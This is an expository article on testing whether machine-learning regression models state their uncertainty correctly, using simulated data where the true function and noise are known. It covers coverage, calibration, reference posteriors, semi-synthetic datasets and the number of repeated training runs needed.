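# Testing a learned model's uncertainty against simulated data with a known truth

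## What it means for a model's uncertainty to be right

Uncertainty quantification is the part of statistics and machine learning that estimates how far off a prediction may be. A model that does this outputs a range or a probability distribution along with its best guess. People use these ranges to decide when to rely on a prediction and when to collect more data, so a bad range can do as much harm as a bad guess. Checking a range requires comparing it with the relevant truth, which is unknown for most real data. It is known for simulated data because whoever writes the simulation chooses the process that generates the outcomes.

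### One prediction, two sources of doubt

In regression, a model predicts a number *y* from an input *x*. The standard assumption is

*y* = *f*(*x*) + noise,

where *f* is the true function, which gives the average outcome at each input, and the noise is random with an average of zero. Its spread may be the same everywhere or may change with *x*.

In a simple example, a model predicts a house's daily electricity use from the outdoor temperature. On days at 0 °C, the true average is 50 kilowatt-hours (kWh), and single days scatter around it with a standard deviation of 4 kWh. Nobody who trains the model knows either number. From a finite record of days, the model estimates the average as 52 kWh. Other records of the same length would give different estimates, which scatter around the true average with a standard deviation of 3 kWh.

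The 4 is noise uncertainty (aleatoric), which more days of data will not remove. The 3 is model uncertainty (epistemic), which is uncertainty about *f* itself and shrinks with more data or a better model. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2021) divides model uncertainty further. Training may miss the best function the model could represent, and the true function may not be one of those functions. Model uncertainty also depends on where the data lie. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrates this with a model that learns a sine curve from points between −π and π. Beyond those limits its predictions go wrong, and its stated uncertainty grows, as it should.

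The variances of independent errors add, so the total standard deviation is √(4² + 3²) = 5. For the next day at 0 °C, a model that has both parts right gives a normal predictive distribution centred on 52 kWh with standard deviation 5. Its 90% prediction interval is 52 ± 8.2, or 43.8 to 60.2, and should contain the next day's actual use. The 90% confidence interval for the function leaves out the noise, so it is 52 ± 4.9, or 47.1 to 56.9. It should contain the true average, and here it does. If more data cut the standard deviation of the function's error from 3 to 0.3, the confidence interval would shrink to about 0.5 kWh on either side, but the prediction interval would shrink only to about 6.6.

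The vocabulary is less settled than this example suggests. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) lists several mathematical quantities that researchers have called epistemic uncertainty, and finds that researchers often confuse a model's predictions with the process that generated the data. Regression with added noise avoids the worst of this confusion because each kind of uncertainty has its own target. Aleatoric uncertainty is about the scatter of outcomes around *f*, and epistemic uncertainty is about *f* itself.

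### Coverage, and the average behind it

Coverage is the fraction of intervals that contain the value they should contain. The nominal level is the probability attached to the intervals, 90% in the example. Coverage only makes sense over some collection of cases, and leaving that collection unstated causes a lot of confusion.

If the trained model and the input stay fixed, the prediction interval from 43.8 to 60.2 contains about 93% of outcomes on new days at 0 °C. Another training dataset might have given a worse estimate of 57, and an interval of the same width around 57 would contain only 62% of outcomes. Averaged over repeated training datasets, coverage is 90%, the nominal level. For one trained model, the confidence interval either contains the true average at 0 °C or doesn't, so its coverage can be measured only by repeating the training on fresh data.

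A test on held-out data averages over many inputs, usually with one trained model and one outcome per input. It therefore measures average coverage, which can be 90% even when the intervals are too wide on mild days and too narrow on cold ones.

Averaging the coverage of confidence intervals over test inputs can be very misleading. Sluijterman and colleagues show this with a straight line through the origin, *y* = *ax* + noise, where only the slope *a* is unknown. Suppose a procedure produces perfect 95% intervals for *a*, and each is converted into an interval for *ax* at every input. The intervals for *ax* contain the true function at every input if the interval for *a* contains the true slope, and otherwise only at zero. A single test set would therefore show coverage of 100% or (leaving out zero) 0%, never 95%, even though the intervals are correct. The line is an extreme case, but coverage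 at one input is related to coverage at others to some degree in any model that uses the same parameters for its predictions at different inputs.

### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration requires correct coverage at every nominal level, so 50% intervals should contain half the outcomes and 90% intervals should contain nine tenths. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) add a second property, sharpness, which is how narrow the forecasts are and can be measured without the outcomes. They recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

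One of their simulations shows why calibration is not enough. Each day the simulation draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and issues that second distribution as the forecast. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the distribution of outcomes over all days together. This forecast gives someone who has to act on a particular day no information specific to that day. Over 10,000 days, both forecasters passed the usual calibration check, but the climatological 90% interval is 4.7 units wide, compared with 3.3 for the ideal one. The climatological interval also has the wrong coverage when the input μ is held fixed, covering 98% of outcomes when μ is 0 and only 63% when μ is 2.

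For yes-or-no outcomes there is a tidy formula for the same point, which *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) uses:

mean squared error = variance of the outcome − sharpness + lack of calibration.

Sharpness here means the part of the outcome's variance that the forecast explains. For a forecast that ignores the input and always gives the overall rate of "yes", the last two terms are both zero, so its error is the full variance of the outcome.

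Favoring sharper predictions can reward a bad model when calibration holds only on average. *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* (2023) gives an example in which inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome at input *x* is spread evenly between 0 and *x*. The task is to give an upper limit that 90% of outcomes stay below. The sensible answer is 0.9*x*, which covers 90% of outcomes at every input. The sharpest answer with 90% average coverage is a limit of *x* for inputs up to 0.9 and 0 for the rest, which covers every outcome in the first group and none in the second. Its average limit is 0.405, against 0.45 for the sensible answer, so it would rank higher if models were judged only on average coverage and sharpness.

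### Why held-out real data cannot settle the question

The common test of an uncertainty method is to set some real data aside and count how many outcomes fall inside their prediction intervals. The trouble is that each outcome is the true function plus noise in a single number. The count therefore tests only the total uncertainty, and errors in the two parts can cancel. Here are three models for the electricity example, all with the same estimate of 52:

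| Stated noise | Stated model uncertainty | 90% prediction interval | 90% confidence interval | True coverage of the confidence interval, over repeated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (correct) | 3 (correct) | 43.8 to 60.2 | 47.1 to 56.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 4 | 43.8 to 60.2 | 45.4 to 58.6 | 97% |
| 4.9 | 1 | 43.8 to 60.2 | 50.4 to 53.6 | 42% |

We couldn't distinguish these models by their prediction intervals, however many held-out days at 0 °C we used. But the third is badly overconfident about the function, and its confidence interval misses the true average of 50.

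Tuning can easily cause such cancelling. Some methods have an adjustable noise setting, and a user who tunes it until the held-out count looks right will let too much noise make up for too little model uncertainty. Sluijterman and colleagues tested whether a good count shows that the model uncertainty is right, using data with the known function (2*x* − 1)³ and a noise standard deviation of 0.2. They trained two methods on 100 simulated datasets of 1,000 points each. The bootstrap retrains a network on resampled data and measures how much the copies disagree. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of one network and measures how much its predictions move. In every run, the prediction intervals of both methods contained close to the right share of test outcomes. But the 80% confidence intervals contained the true function in all 100 runs at some inputs and in hardly any runs at others.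 On a real dataset, only the prediction intervals could have been checked, because the true function would be unknown.

With many outcomes at the same input, one could estimate the noise from their scatter and *f* from their average, but real datasets seldom include them. Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) point out in *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* that in the ordinary machine-learning setting, nobody has the true distribution of outcomes at an input or more than one draw from it. One outcome cannot show whether the interval around it had the right width, and pooling outcomes from neighbouring inputs gives only an average over those inputs. One exception is *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), which used five groups of test data and counted two as having a known noise level: computer simulations of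 deforming materials, and face photographs with several labels each.

Researchers often fall back on indirect tests, such as whether stated model uncertainty rises for inputs unlike the training data. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, object that passing such a test does not show that the uncertainty is correct, and that even perfect model uncertainty can fail it. That seems right, and it is the main argument for using simulated data with a known truth. When *f* and the noise are both known, researchers can compare each kind of uncertainty with its own target, over as many outcomes and training datasets as computing time allows.

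### Priors, simulators and conformal intervals

Bayesian statistics describes uncertainty about an unknown quantity with a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with data to get the posterior. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a thrown ball. The unknown is the throwing angle, and the data are the distance, which is affected by wind and measurement error. The prior is a bell curve over angles, cut off at 0 and 90 degrees. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each angle by the probability of the measured distance at that angle, then rescales the results to sum to one. For a distance of 13 metres, the posterior has two peaks, because a low throw and a high throw both land there, while a throw at an angle in between goes further.

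With real data, the choice of prior is a judgement. In a simulation, the true value can come from a known prior, and conditioning that prior on the data gives the reference posterior, which describes the correct uncertainty given those data. Wizgall and colleagues apply this to whole functions. Comparing a model with the reference posterior helps in a case where comparing it with the true function *f* alone works badly. A model may match *f* by luck in a region where it has almost no data. Its error there is zero, but its uncertainty should be large because the data could not have shown that the guess was good.

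Many scientific simulators can easily generate data from parameters but give no usable formula for the probability of the data. Simulation-based inference learns from simulator runs instead. One draws parameters from the prior, runs the simulator on each, and trains a network on the resulting pairs. The network, called a neural posterior estimator, takes the data and outputs a distribution over the parameters. It is trained to place high probability on the parameters that produced each dataset. Deistler and colleagues trained one on 1,000 simulated throws and then obtained posteriors for distances of 13, 15 and 16 metres without any new simulation. These networks need checking, and *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) recounts a 2022 finding that common algorithms can produce overconfident posteriors. A network that returns the prior whatever the data is the counterpart of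 the climatological forecaster. It can pass simulation-based calibration, a standard test on the ranks of the true parameters, so *GenSBI* (2026), which presents a software library for such inference, recommends a separate test of how informative the posterior is.

Conformal prediction starts from any trained model and sizes its intervals from errors on held-out data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a simple version that measures the size of the model's error on each of 99 held-out cases. A 90% interval then extends above and below each new prediction by the 90th smallest of these errors. The guarantee requires that the held-out cases and the new one be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, as with independent draws from one process. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks,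 so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 (or slightly more if there are ties), in which case the interval contains the true value. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the intervals will be wide.

The guarantee holds on average over both the held-out cases and the new case, as *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) explains. With independent data and no ties, the formula in Angelopoulos and colleagues shows that actual coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across sets of 99 held-out cases, and just under 1 point across sets of 999. The guarantee does not apply at a single input, and no method can guarantee coverage for every input and every data distribution without giving uselessly large sets. Because the held-out errors mix noise with error in the estimated function, the guarantee applies to prediction intervals, and the confidence interval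 for the function remains untested.

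## Building simulated data with a known truth

A simulated regression dataset needs inputs, a true function *f* and a noise level at every input. Researchers write the function by hand, fit it to a real dataset, draw it at random from a prior, or take it from a scientific simulator. The choice affects how realistic the data are and whether a reference posterior is available, since a posterior requires a prior.

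### Writing the function by hand

The simplest method is to pick a formula and add noise of a chosen size. A common choice for several inputs is the Friedman function, which *Confidence intervals for the random forest generalization error* (2021) uses:

*y* = 10 sin(π*x*₁*x*₂) + 20(*x*₃ − ½)² + 10*x*₄ + 5*x*₅ + noise.

There are ten inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The last five inputs have no effect on the outcome, so a model has to learn to ignore them.

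Noise can also enter through the inputs. *DeepUQ* (2024) tests both input noise and outcome noise on the line *y* = *mx*. An error in *x* shifts *y* by *m* times as much, so input noise with standard deviation *s* gives a true uncertainty of *ms* in the outcome. In *Deeply Uncertain* (2020), Caldeira and Nord do the same kind of calculation for a simulated pendulum experiment. The calculation needs care near the ends of the input range. Suppose the true inputs lie between 0 and 1, and noise produces a recorded input of exactly 0. The true input cannot be negative, so its average is above 0, and if *m* is positive, so is the average outcome. The correct function for a model trained on recorded inputs therefore bends at the edges, even though the formula is a straight line.

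Writing the function by hand gives full control and an unlimited supply of fresh training data, so one can measure the coverage of confidence intervals directly at any input. The obvious drawback, which Sluijterman and colleagues point out, is that the function may not resemble anything in the real world. A less obvious drawback is that a single function has no reference posterior, so there is no correct size for the model uncertainty after one particular training dataset.

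Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, ran into this problem with the function sin(*x*) + 0.05*x*, using noisy observations in some regions and none in others. Klein could compare each model's noise estimate with the true noise, but had no true value for model uncertainty and instead measured its correlation with the scarcity of training data. The network with the highest correlation clearly understated its uncertainty in the regions without data. Correlation can miss this error because halving every uncertainty estimate leaves the correlation unchanged.

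### Fitting the truth to a real dataset

Semi-synthetic data keep the inputs of a real dataset and replace its outcomes. Sluijterman and colleagues do this with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees:

1. Train a forest on the real inputs and outcomes. Its predictions become the true function *f*(*x*).
2. Subtract these predictions from the real outcomes and square the differences.
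3. Train another forest to predict the squared differences from the inputs. Its predictions become the true noise variance σ²(*x*).
4. At each real input, draw a new outcome from a normal distribution with mean *f*(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*).

They applied this to the Boston Housing data, which have 506 rows and 13 inputs, using 100 trees per forest and a maximum depth of 3. They used the real inputs because the dependencies between them are hard to simulate. Repeating step 4 gives as many datasets as the test needs.

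The forest doesn't have to predict house prices well, because it is the truth by definition from step 4 onwards. But the true function then inherits the forest's quirks, so it moves in steps and stays constant beyond the outermost training inputs. A test that extends past the edge of the data therefore favours models that level off over models that continue a trend. The noise variance only approximates that of the real data, because the squared differences in step 2 include the forest's own errors. Deeper trees would instead follow the outcomes too closely and make the differences too small, unless one computed them on held-out rows.

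*TabMGP* (2025) uses a fitted neural network in place of the forest. It argues that fully real data have no exactly known target, while fully synthetic data tend to have unrealistically simple inputs. For yes-or-no outcomes, it assigns "yes" whenever the network's probability of "yes" is above 0.5. The same input therefore always gets the same answer, which removes the noise. A test of noise uncertainty would have to draw each answer at random using the network's probability.

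### Drawing the function from a prior

Neither a formula nor a fitted forest comes from a prior, so neither gives a reference posterior. Wizgall and colleagues get one by drawing the function at random. They take the inputs of 13 real datasets and drop the outcomes, apart from using them to choose settings for one of the priors. Then they do the following:

1. Choose a prior over functions and a noise variance at every input.
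2. Draw one function from the prior. This is the true function.
3. Add noise to its values at the training inputs. The result is the training sample, which is all that the model under test receives.
4. Condition the same prior on the training sample. The result is the reference posterior.

In the electricity example, suppose the prior for the true average at 0 °C is normal with mean 50 kWh and standard deviation 4, and the noise also has standard deviation 4. The computer draws a true average of 55, then daily use of 51, 53 and 58 on three days. Because the two standard deviations are equal, the prior mean counts as much as one day of data. The posterior mean is therefore (50 + 51 + 53 + 58)/4 = 53, and the posterior variance is 16/4 = 4. The 90% interval runs from 49.7 to 56.3 and contains the true average of 55.

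The same calculation works for a whole function if the prior is a Gaussian process, which gives the function's values at any set of inputs a joint normal distribution. With a prior mean of zero and normal noise of known variance, the posterior mean *m*(*x*) and posterior variance *v*(*x*) are

*m*(*x*) = **k**ᵀ(**K** + **Σ**)⁻¹**y**

*v*(*x*) = *k*(*x*, *x*) − **k**ᵀ(**K** + **Σ**)⁻¹**k**.

Here **y** holds the training outcomes, **K** the prior covariances between function values at the training inputs, and **k** the prior covariances between the value at *x* and those values. **Σ** has the noise variances on its diagonal, and *k*(*x*, *x*) is the prior variance at *x*. With a single training point, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the posterior variance is 1 − *c*²/1.25, where *c* is the prior covariance between the function's values at *x* and at the training point.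 The posterior variance is 0.2 at the training point, 0.8 where *c* has fallen to 0.5, and 1 far from the data, where *c* is zero and the posterior is the same as the prior.

The reference posterior is correct by construction. If we ran steps 2 and 3 a huge number of times and kept only the runs that produced one particular training sample, the true functions in those runs would be distributed according to the posterior, by the definition of conditioning. So, given the sample, the true function is a draw from the reference posterior. This holds even if the prior is unrealistic, because the posterior is still correct for the unrealistic tasks that prior generates.

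However, the guarantee holds only on average over functions drawn from the prior. In the electricity example, the 90% interval contains the true average in 90% of runs if each run draws a new true average from the prior. Coverage would be 94% if every run used a true average of 50, but only 68% if every run used 60. So a model that does Bayesian inference perfectly can still miss its nominal coverage on a hand-written function because that function is unusual under its prior.

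The reference posterior also uses information that the tested model usually lacks. Wizgall and colleagues give it the exact prior and noise variance. A model that has to estimate the noise from the data may reasonably be somewhat less certain.

The computation can still introduce errors. The Gaussian process posterior has an exact formula, but Wizgall and colleagues also use two priors whose posteriors do not: sums of 200 regression trees, and small neural networks with random weights. For these they use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through possible functions that, if run for long enough, visits them in proportion to their posterior probability. A walk that stops too early can miss whole groups of plausible functions, and a good model would then look bad against the faulty reference. Coding errors can have the same effect, for instance if step 4 uses a slightly different prior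 from step 2. To prevent this, Wizgall and colleagues define each prior once and use that definition in both steps.

They then test the reference posteriors themselves, on all 3,120 simulated tasks:

- They rank the true function's value among 1,000 posterior draws. The ranks are evenly distributed, as they should be, and the 90% intervals contain the truth at 90% of the evaluation points for each kind of prior.
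- Draws from the prior that ignored the data would pass both of those checks, so they also compare the posterior mean with the true function. The median correlation is between 0.94 and 1.00, depending on the prior.
- For the neural networks, they run four separate random walks per task and reject the task if the walks disagree too much at any evaluation point. This removed 5.3% of tasks with training data everywhere and 8.6% of those with an empty outer region.
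- For the tree prior, they made the warm-up period four times longer on two of the largest datasets. Coverage changed by less than 0.3 percentage points and the posterior standard deviation by at most about 5%.

These are good checks. The main limitation of the approach is that sampling takes so much computation that the neural networks have only one hidden layer of 50 units, which may make the functions smoother than larger networks would. A prior can also favour models built on similar assumptions, so it helps to use several priors.

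### Using a scientific simulator

In simulation-based inference, the computer draws the simulator's parameters from a prior instead of drawing a function. This makes the simulated data more realistic, because the simulator contains the mechanism that scientists believe produces the real data. But step 4 becomes difficult when the probability of the data has no usable formula.

*Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (2021) offers a set of tasks with precomputed reference posteriors. *Two-Phase Rapid Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Simulators* (2026) builds on these and describes how to get 10,000 posterior draws for each observation. For one simulator, the sampler draws the simulator's internal noise, solves for the parameters that would have produced the observation with that noise, and rejects any outside the prior's range. The Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey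 allows a different method because the probability of its data has a formula. Its differential equations have no randomness, so all the noise comes from measurement.

Another method is rejection sampling, which draws candidates from an approximate posterior and keeps each with a probability that corrects for the approximation. Here the approximate posterior is a neural network's output with a 10% share of the prior mixed in, so that it covers all plausible parameters. To switch to a different prior, one can resample existing draws with weights equal to the new prior divided by the old one. This fails if the new prior allows parameters that the old one excluded.

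All of these shortcuts work only for simulators with convenient mathematics, but scientists mostly want neural posterior estimators for simulators without it. For those, only the true parameters are available, which is enough to test ranks and coverage but not to compare a network's posterior with the correct one for a given observation.

### What to compare the model with

A model's estimate of the noise can be compared with the true noise variance σ²(*x*). Its estimate of model uncertainty can be compared with the squared error of the prediction against the true function, the variance of the reference posterior, or the posterior risk. Wizgall and colleagues prefer posterior risk, which is the expected loss of the model's prediction, including noise in the outcomes, over all the functions that remain plausible given the training sample.

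For squared loss, posterior risk splits into three parts. Write *g*(*x*) for the model's prediction. If the true function were some fixed *f*, the average squared error on new outcomes would be σ²(*x*) + (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))². Averaging the last term over the reference posterior gives the variance of *f*(*x*) around its mean *m*(*x*), plus the squared distance from that mean to the prediction. So

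posterior risk = σ²(*x*) + *v*(*x*) + (*g*(*x*) − *m*(*x*))².

The cross terms vanish because the noise and the difference *f*(*x*) − *m*(*x*) both average to zero. Wizgall and colleagues count the noise variance as aleatoric uncertainty and the other two terms together as epistemic uncertainty.

The table below shows this calculation for the electricity example at two temperatures. At 0 °C there are three days of data, as before. At −15 °C there are no days with similar temperatures, so the posterior is the same as the prior, which has mean 65 and standard deviation 4.

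| | 0 °C | −15 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction (kWh) | 56 | 68 |
| Posterior mean (kWh) | 53 | 65 |
| Noise variance | 16 | 16 |
| Posterior variance | 4 | 16 |
| Squared distance of prediction from posterior mean | 9 | 9 |
| Posterior risk | 29 | 41 |
| True average in this simulation (kWh) | 55 | 68 |
| Squared error against the true average | 1 | 0 |

The model's prediction at −15 °C is right only by luck. Under the reference posterior, the true average has only about a 15% chance of being within 1 kWh of that prediction, and posterior risk puts the model's epistemic uncertainty there at 25, compared with 13 at 0 °C. If uncertainty were judged by error against the true function, there would be none at −15 °C, and a model that claimed near certainty there would score well.

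Posterior variance isn't affected by luck, but it also doesn't depend on the model's prediction. If the model had predicted 63 kWh at 0 °C, which is 10 kWh from the posterior mean, the posterior variance would still be 4, but the posterior risk would rise to 120.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, instead score uncertainty estimates by how well they identify regret, which is the error against the one realised truth. They treat the posterior average as an estimate of regret. To measure regret on real data, they use datasets in which many people labelled each item. Scoring against one truth makes sense for a model in use, because only one truth applies in that setting.

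The two views agree if the simulation draws many functions, because the squared error against the truth, averaged over the reference posterior, equals the epistemic part of posterior risk. Drawing fresh training data for one hand-written function does not make them agree. For example, a model that levels off outside its data will be right every time if the function also levels off there.

The target that a model's uncertainty is compared with should therefore depend on the question. For the coverage of confidence intervals, the right target is the true function, provided the test repeats the training many times. For uncertainty after one training sample, posterior variance measures how much uncertainty remains given the data, and posterior risk measures how far off the actual prediction is likely to be. Posterior risk is hard for a model's own estimate to match, because a method that could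 detect the prediction's distance from *m*(*x*) could remove it by changing the prediction.

Researchers can also use the known error for training. Ye, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?*, computed the error, meaning the difference between the prediction and the true function, on 50,000 simulated datasets and trained a network to predict the error's distribution. The network then produces confidence intervals for the function on new datasets, where the error is unknown.

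### Features to vary on purpose

A test on one easy dataset shows little, so it is worth varying the conditions that tend to cause problems, preferably one at a time.

Uneven noise is the easiest to add. Sluijterman and colleagues use a standard deviation of 0.1 + *x*² for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, which rises from 0.1 in the middle to 0.35 at both ends. A model that assumes constant noise will then be wrong at the edges even with plenty of data. Wizgall and colleagues use four patterns: constant noise, a smooth rise in one direction, two separate noisy regions, and a sudden jump. They keep the average noise variance the same in all four, so only the location of the noise changes. On their wine dataset, for example, the standard deviation is 0.47 in the constant pattern and ranges from 0.17 to 0.78 in the smooth one.

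Input density affects how much a model can learn in each region. Sluijterman and colleagues drew inputs from a distribution with two peaks, leaving few points between −0.2 and 0.1. Klein's sine data have gaps with no training points between regions that have plenty, which test whether uncertainty rises inside the data range as well as outside it. However, the regions with half as many points also have five times the noise (0.25 instead of 0.05), so if a model does badly there, it is hard to tell whether the cause is fewer points or more noise.

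Testing a model's uncertainty at the edges of the data requires leaving some of the outermost points out of training. With one input, these are the points with the lowest and highest values. With several inputs, Wizgall and colleagues sort the rows by their distance from the average input, using a distance that accounts for the inputs' different scales and correlations, and divide them into five equal shells. In one version, 20% of the training data comes from each shell. In the other, 25% comes from each of the four inner shells and none from the outermost, so about a fifth of the evaluation points lie where the model has no training data. Both versions use the same number of training points, so any difference in results comes from where the points are.

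Dimension and sample size matter as well. In *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023) used 2, 4, 8 and 16 inputs and between 128 and 1,024 training points, with 100 fresh training datasets for each combination. The true function in their main example is the sum of the sines of the inputs. The layout is good, but the function is easy to learn because the inputs lie between 0 and 0.2, where sin *x* is almost equal to *x*, which makes the function nearly linear. They also checked the intervals only at the centre of the range.

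Adding inputs also puts more of the data near an edge. If inputs are independent and spread evenly over their ranges, 10% of points lie in the lowest or highest 5% of the range when there is one input. With ten inputs, 65% of points are that close to an end of the range for at least one input.

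## Running a coverage test at each input

Coverage at an input is a frequency over repeated training, so measuring it requires training the model many times. Statisticians have long run these tests for single quantities, such as a treatment effect. In 2021, Sluijterman and colleagues proposed the version for regression models to replace the usual count on one held-out test set.

### The procedure

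1. Choose a true function *f*(*x*) and a noise level σ(*x*), and fix a set of training inputs and a set of test inputs.
2. Draw new outcomes at the training inputs.
3. Train the model from scratch. At every test input, build a prediction interval and a confidence interval for the function, at several nominal levels (such as 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 100 times.
5. At each test input, work out how often the intervals from the 100 runs contain what they should contain.

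It helps to picture the results as a table with one row per run and one column per test input. The usual test-set fraction is the average of a single row. For run *j*, with *m* test inputs and prediction intervals PI, it is

test-set fraction = (1/*m*) Σᵢ 1[*y*ᵢ is in PIⱼ(*x*ᵢ)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Coverage at an input is the average of a column. With *n* runs, a new outcome *Y* at input *x*, and confidence intervals CI, the two versions are

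prediction coverage at *x* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ P(*Y* is in PIⱼ(*x*))

confidence coverage at *x* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ 1[*f*(*x*) is in CIⱼ(*x*)].

To compare methods with one number, Sluijterman and colleagues take the difference between the coverage at each test input and the nominal level, square it, and average over the test inputs. They call this the Brier score, and lower is better. It splits into two parts:

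score = (average coverage − nominal level)² + variance of coverage across inputs.

The fraction of test-set outcomes that fall inside their intervals measures only average coverage. If 90% intervals cover 80% of outcomes at half the inputs and 100% at the other half, average coverage is exactly 90%, but the score, which is the mean squared difference between the coverage at each input and 90%, is 0.01. Sluijterman and colleagues also report the average width of the intervals as a measure of sharpness.

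A coverage test can keep the training inputs fixed across simulated datasets or redraw them each time. *Uncertainty Quantification of Machine Learning Models* (Sluijterman, 2025) defines coverage with the training inputs fixed and only the outcomes redrawn, but its experiments on simple functions draw new inputs in every run. Fixing the inputs gives the coverage for one arrangement of the data, including any gaps it has. Redrawing them averages over arrangements, so the effect of a gap that appears in only some of the datasets will be harder to see.

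Each run should also use new random starting weights, because randomness in training contributes to the model's error. Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, warn that some software resets the random number generator internally, which can make the runs almost identical. To check for this, they suggest displaying the generator's state, running the command twice, and displaying the state after each run. If the state changes after the first run but not after the second, the software is resetting it. They also recommend saving the state at the start of every run, so that a failed run can be repeated and examined. Failed runs should be recorded too, because training probably fails more often on unusual datasets, and leaving those out would distort the coverage.

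### Exact coverage when the noise is known

For a prediction interval, there is no need to draw test outcomes at all. Suppose one run gives the interval [*L*, *R*] at some input, where new outcomes are normal with mean *f* and standard deviation σ. Subtracting *f* and dividing by σ turns the outcome into a standard normal variable *Z*, so the outcome is inside the interval exactly when *Z* is between (*L* − *f*)/σ and (*R* − *f*)/σ. Writing Φ(*z*) for the probability that *Z* is below *z*, we get

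coverage of [*L*, *R*] = Φ((*R* − *f*)/σ) − Φ((*L* − *f*)/σ).

A correct 90% interval for a known function extends 1.645σ on either side of *f*. There are two basic ways to spoil it:

- **Wrong centre.** If the interval shifts up by one noise standard deviation, its ends are at −0.645 and 2.645 in units of σ. Coverage is Φ(2.645) − Φ(−0.645) = 0.996 − 0.259, or about 74%.
- **Wrong width.** If the interval is 20% too narrow, it extends only 1.316σ on either side. Coverage is Φ(1.316) − Φ(−1.316) = 0.906 − 0.094, or about 81%.

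Small shifts reduce coverage only slightly, because the interval gains on one side much of what it loses on the other. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation still leaves coverage at 89%.

Sluijterman and colleagues note that drawing outcomes gives less consistent results than using the formula. For the 90% prediction interval in the electricity example from the start, 100 runs with one drawn outcome each give a measured coverage with a standard error of 3 percentage points. With the formula, the only remaining error comes from differences between training runs, and the standard error falls to 0.9 points. Reaching the same precision with single drawn outcomes would take about 1,200 runs.

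For other kinds of noise, one can replace Φ with the distribution function of that noise. If that function has no convenient formula, drawing many outcomes per run gives approximately the same answer. *Scalable Subsampling Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) does this with 500 simulated training sets of 10,000 or 20,000 points, and computes coverage separately at each of ten test points.

This shortcut doesn't work for confidence intervals, because each run shows only whether the interval at each input contains the true value. Testing them therefore takes more runs.

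### Many test points from one run are not independent trials

Coverage at each input has to be measured over repeated training runs. Training once and using thousands of test inputs would save computing time, but the results may not be independent. In the earlier example of a line through the origin, the intervals from one run at non-zero inputs either all contain the true value or all miss it, so a million test inputs would still amount to a single trial. Repeating the training 1,000 times would correctly show coverage close to 95% at each non-zero input.

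Prediction intervals have a milder form of the same problem. Sluijterman fitted a straight line to 25 points with a little noise and built 80% prediction intervals from the textbook formula, which is exactly correct in this setting. Over 500 repetitions, the fraction of 500 test points that fell inside their intervals ranged from 0.58 to 0.92. If the test points had been independent trials, almost all of the repetitions would have given a fraction between 0.75 and 0.85. The extra spread comes from errors in the fitted line, which affect all 500 intervals in a run. Someone who ran the test once and got 0.58 would therefore have rejected a correct method.

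The loss of information has a simple formula. If the hits and misses at any two of *m* test inputs have correlation *r*, the *m* inputs are worth

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent trials. With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 test inputs are worth about ten trials, and adding more inputs can never take the number above ten.

The same formula applies to runs that share data. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) tests confidence intervals for the average outcome at 343 inputs, using 1,000 intervals at each. To save work, it generates 50 sets of unlabelled data per input and uses each with 20 sets of labelled data, and it describes the result as 50 independent clusters. If intervals in the same cluster had a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 intervals would measure coverage about as precisely as 345 independent ones.

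Sometimes the goal is to test a particular trained model, such as a neural posterior estimator that users will train once and apply to many observations. Testing one trained network on many simulated datasets is then the right design, but the error bars have a narrower meaning. *RECAP* (2026), which presents a calibration method for simulation-based inference, uses 1,000 to 5,000 datasets per target. It says that its error bars describe the evaluation with the fitted procedures held fixed, so they leave out how much coverage might change if the network were retrained.

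### How many runs are enough

If the true coverage at an input is *c*, the number of hits in *n* independent runs follows a binomial distribution, and the measured coverage has a standard error of

√(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*).

In percentage points, this gives:

| Runs | True coverage 80% | True coverage 90% | True coverage 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
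| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

After 100 runs, a measured coverage from 84% to 96% is compatible with a correct 90% confidence interval. Sluijterman says more runs are better but 100 work well enough for a comparison. That seems fair for finding intervals that almost always or almost never miss the true value, but 100 runs are too few to show that an interval's coverage is correct to within a couple of percentage points.

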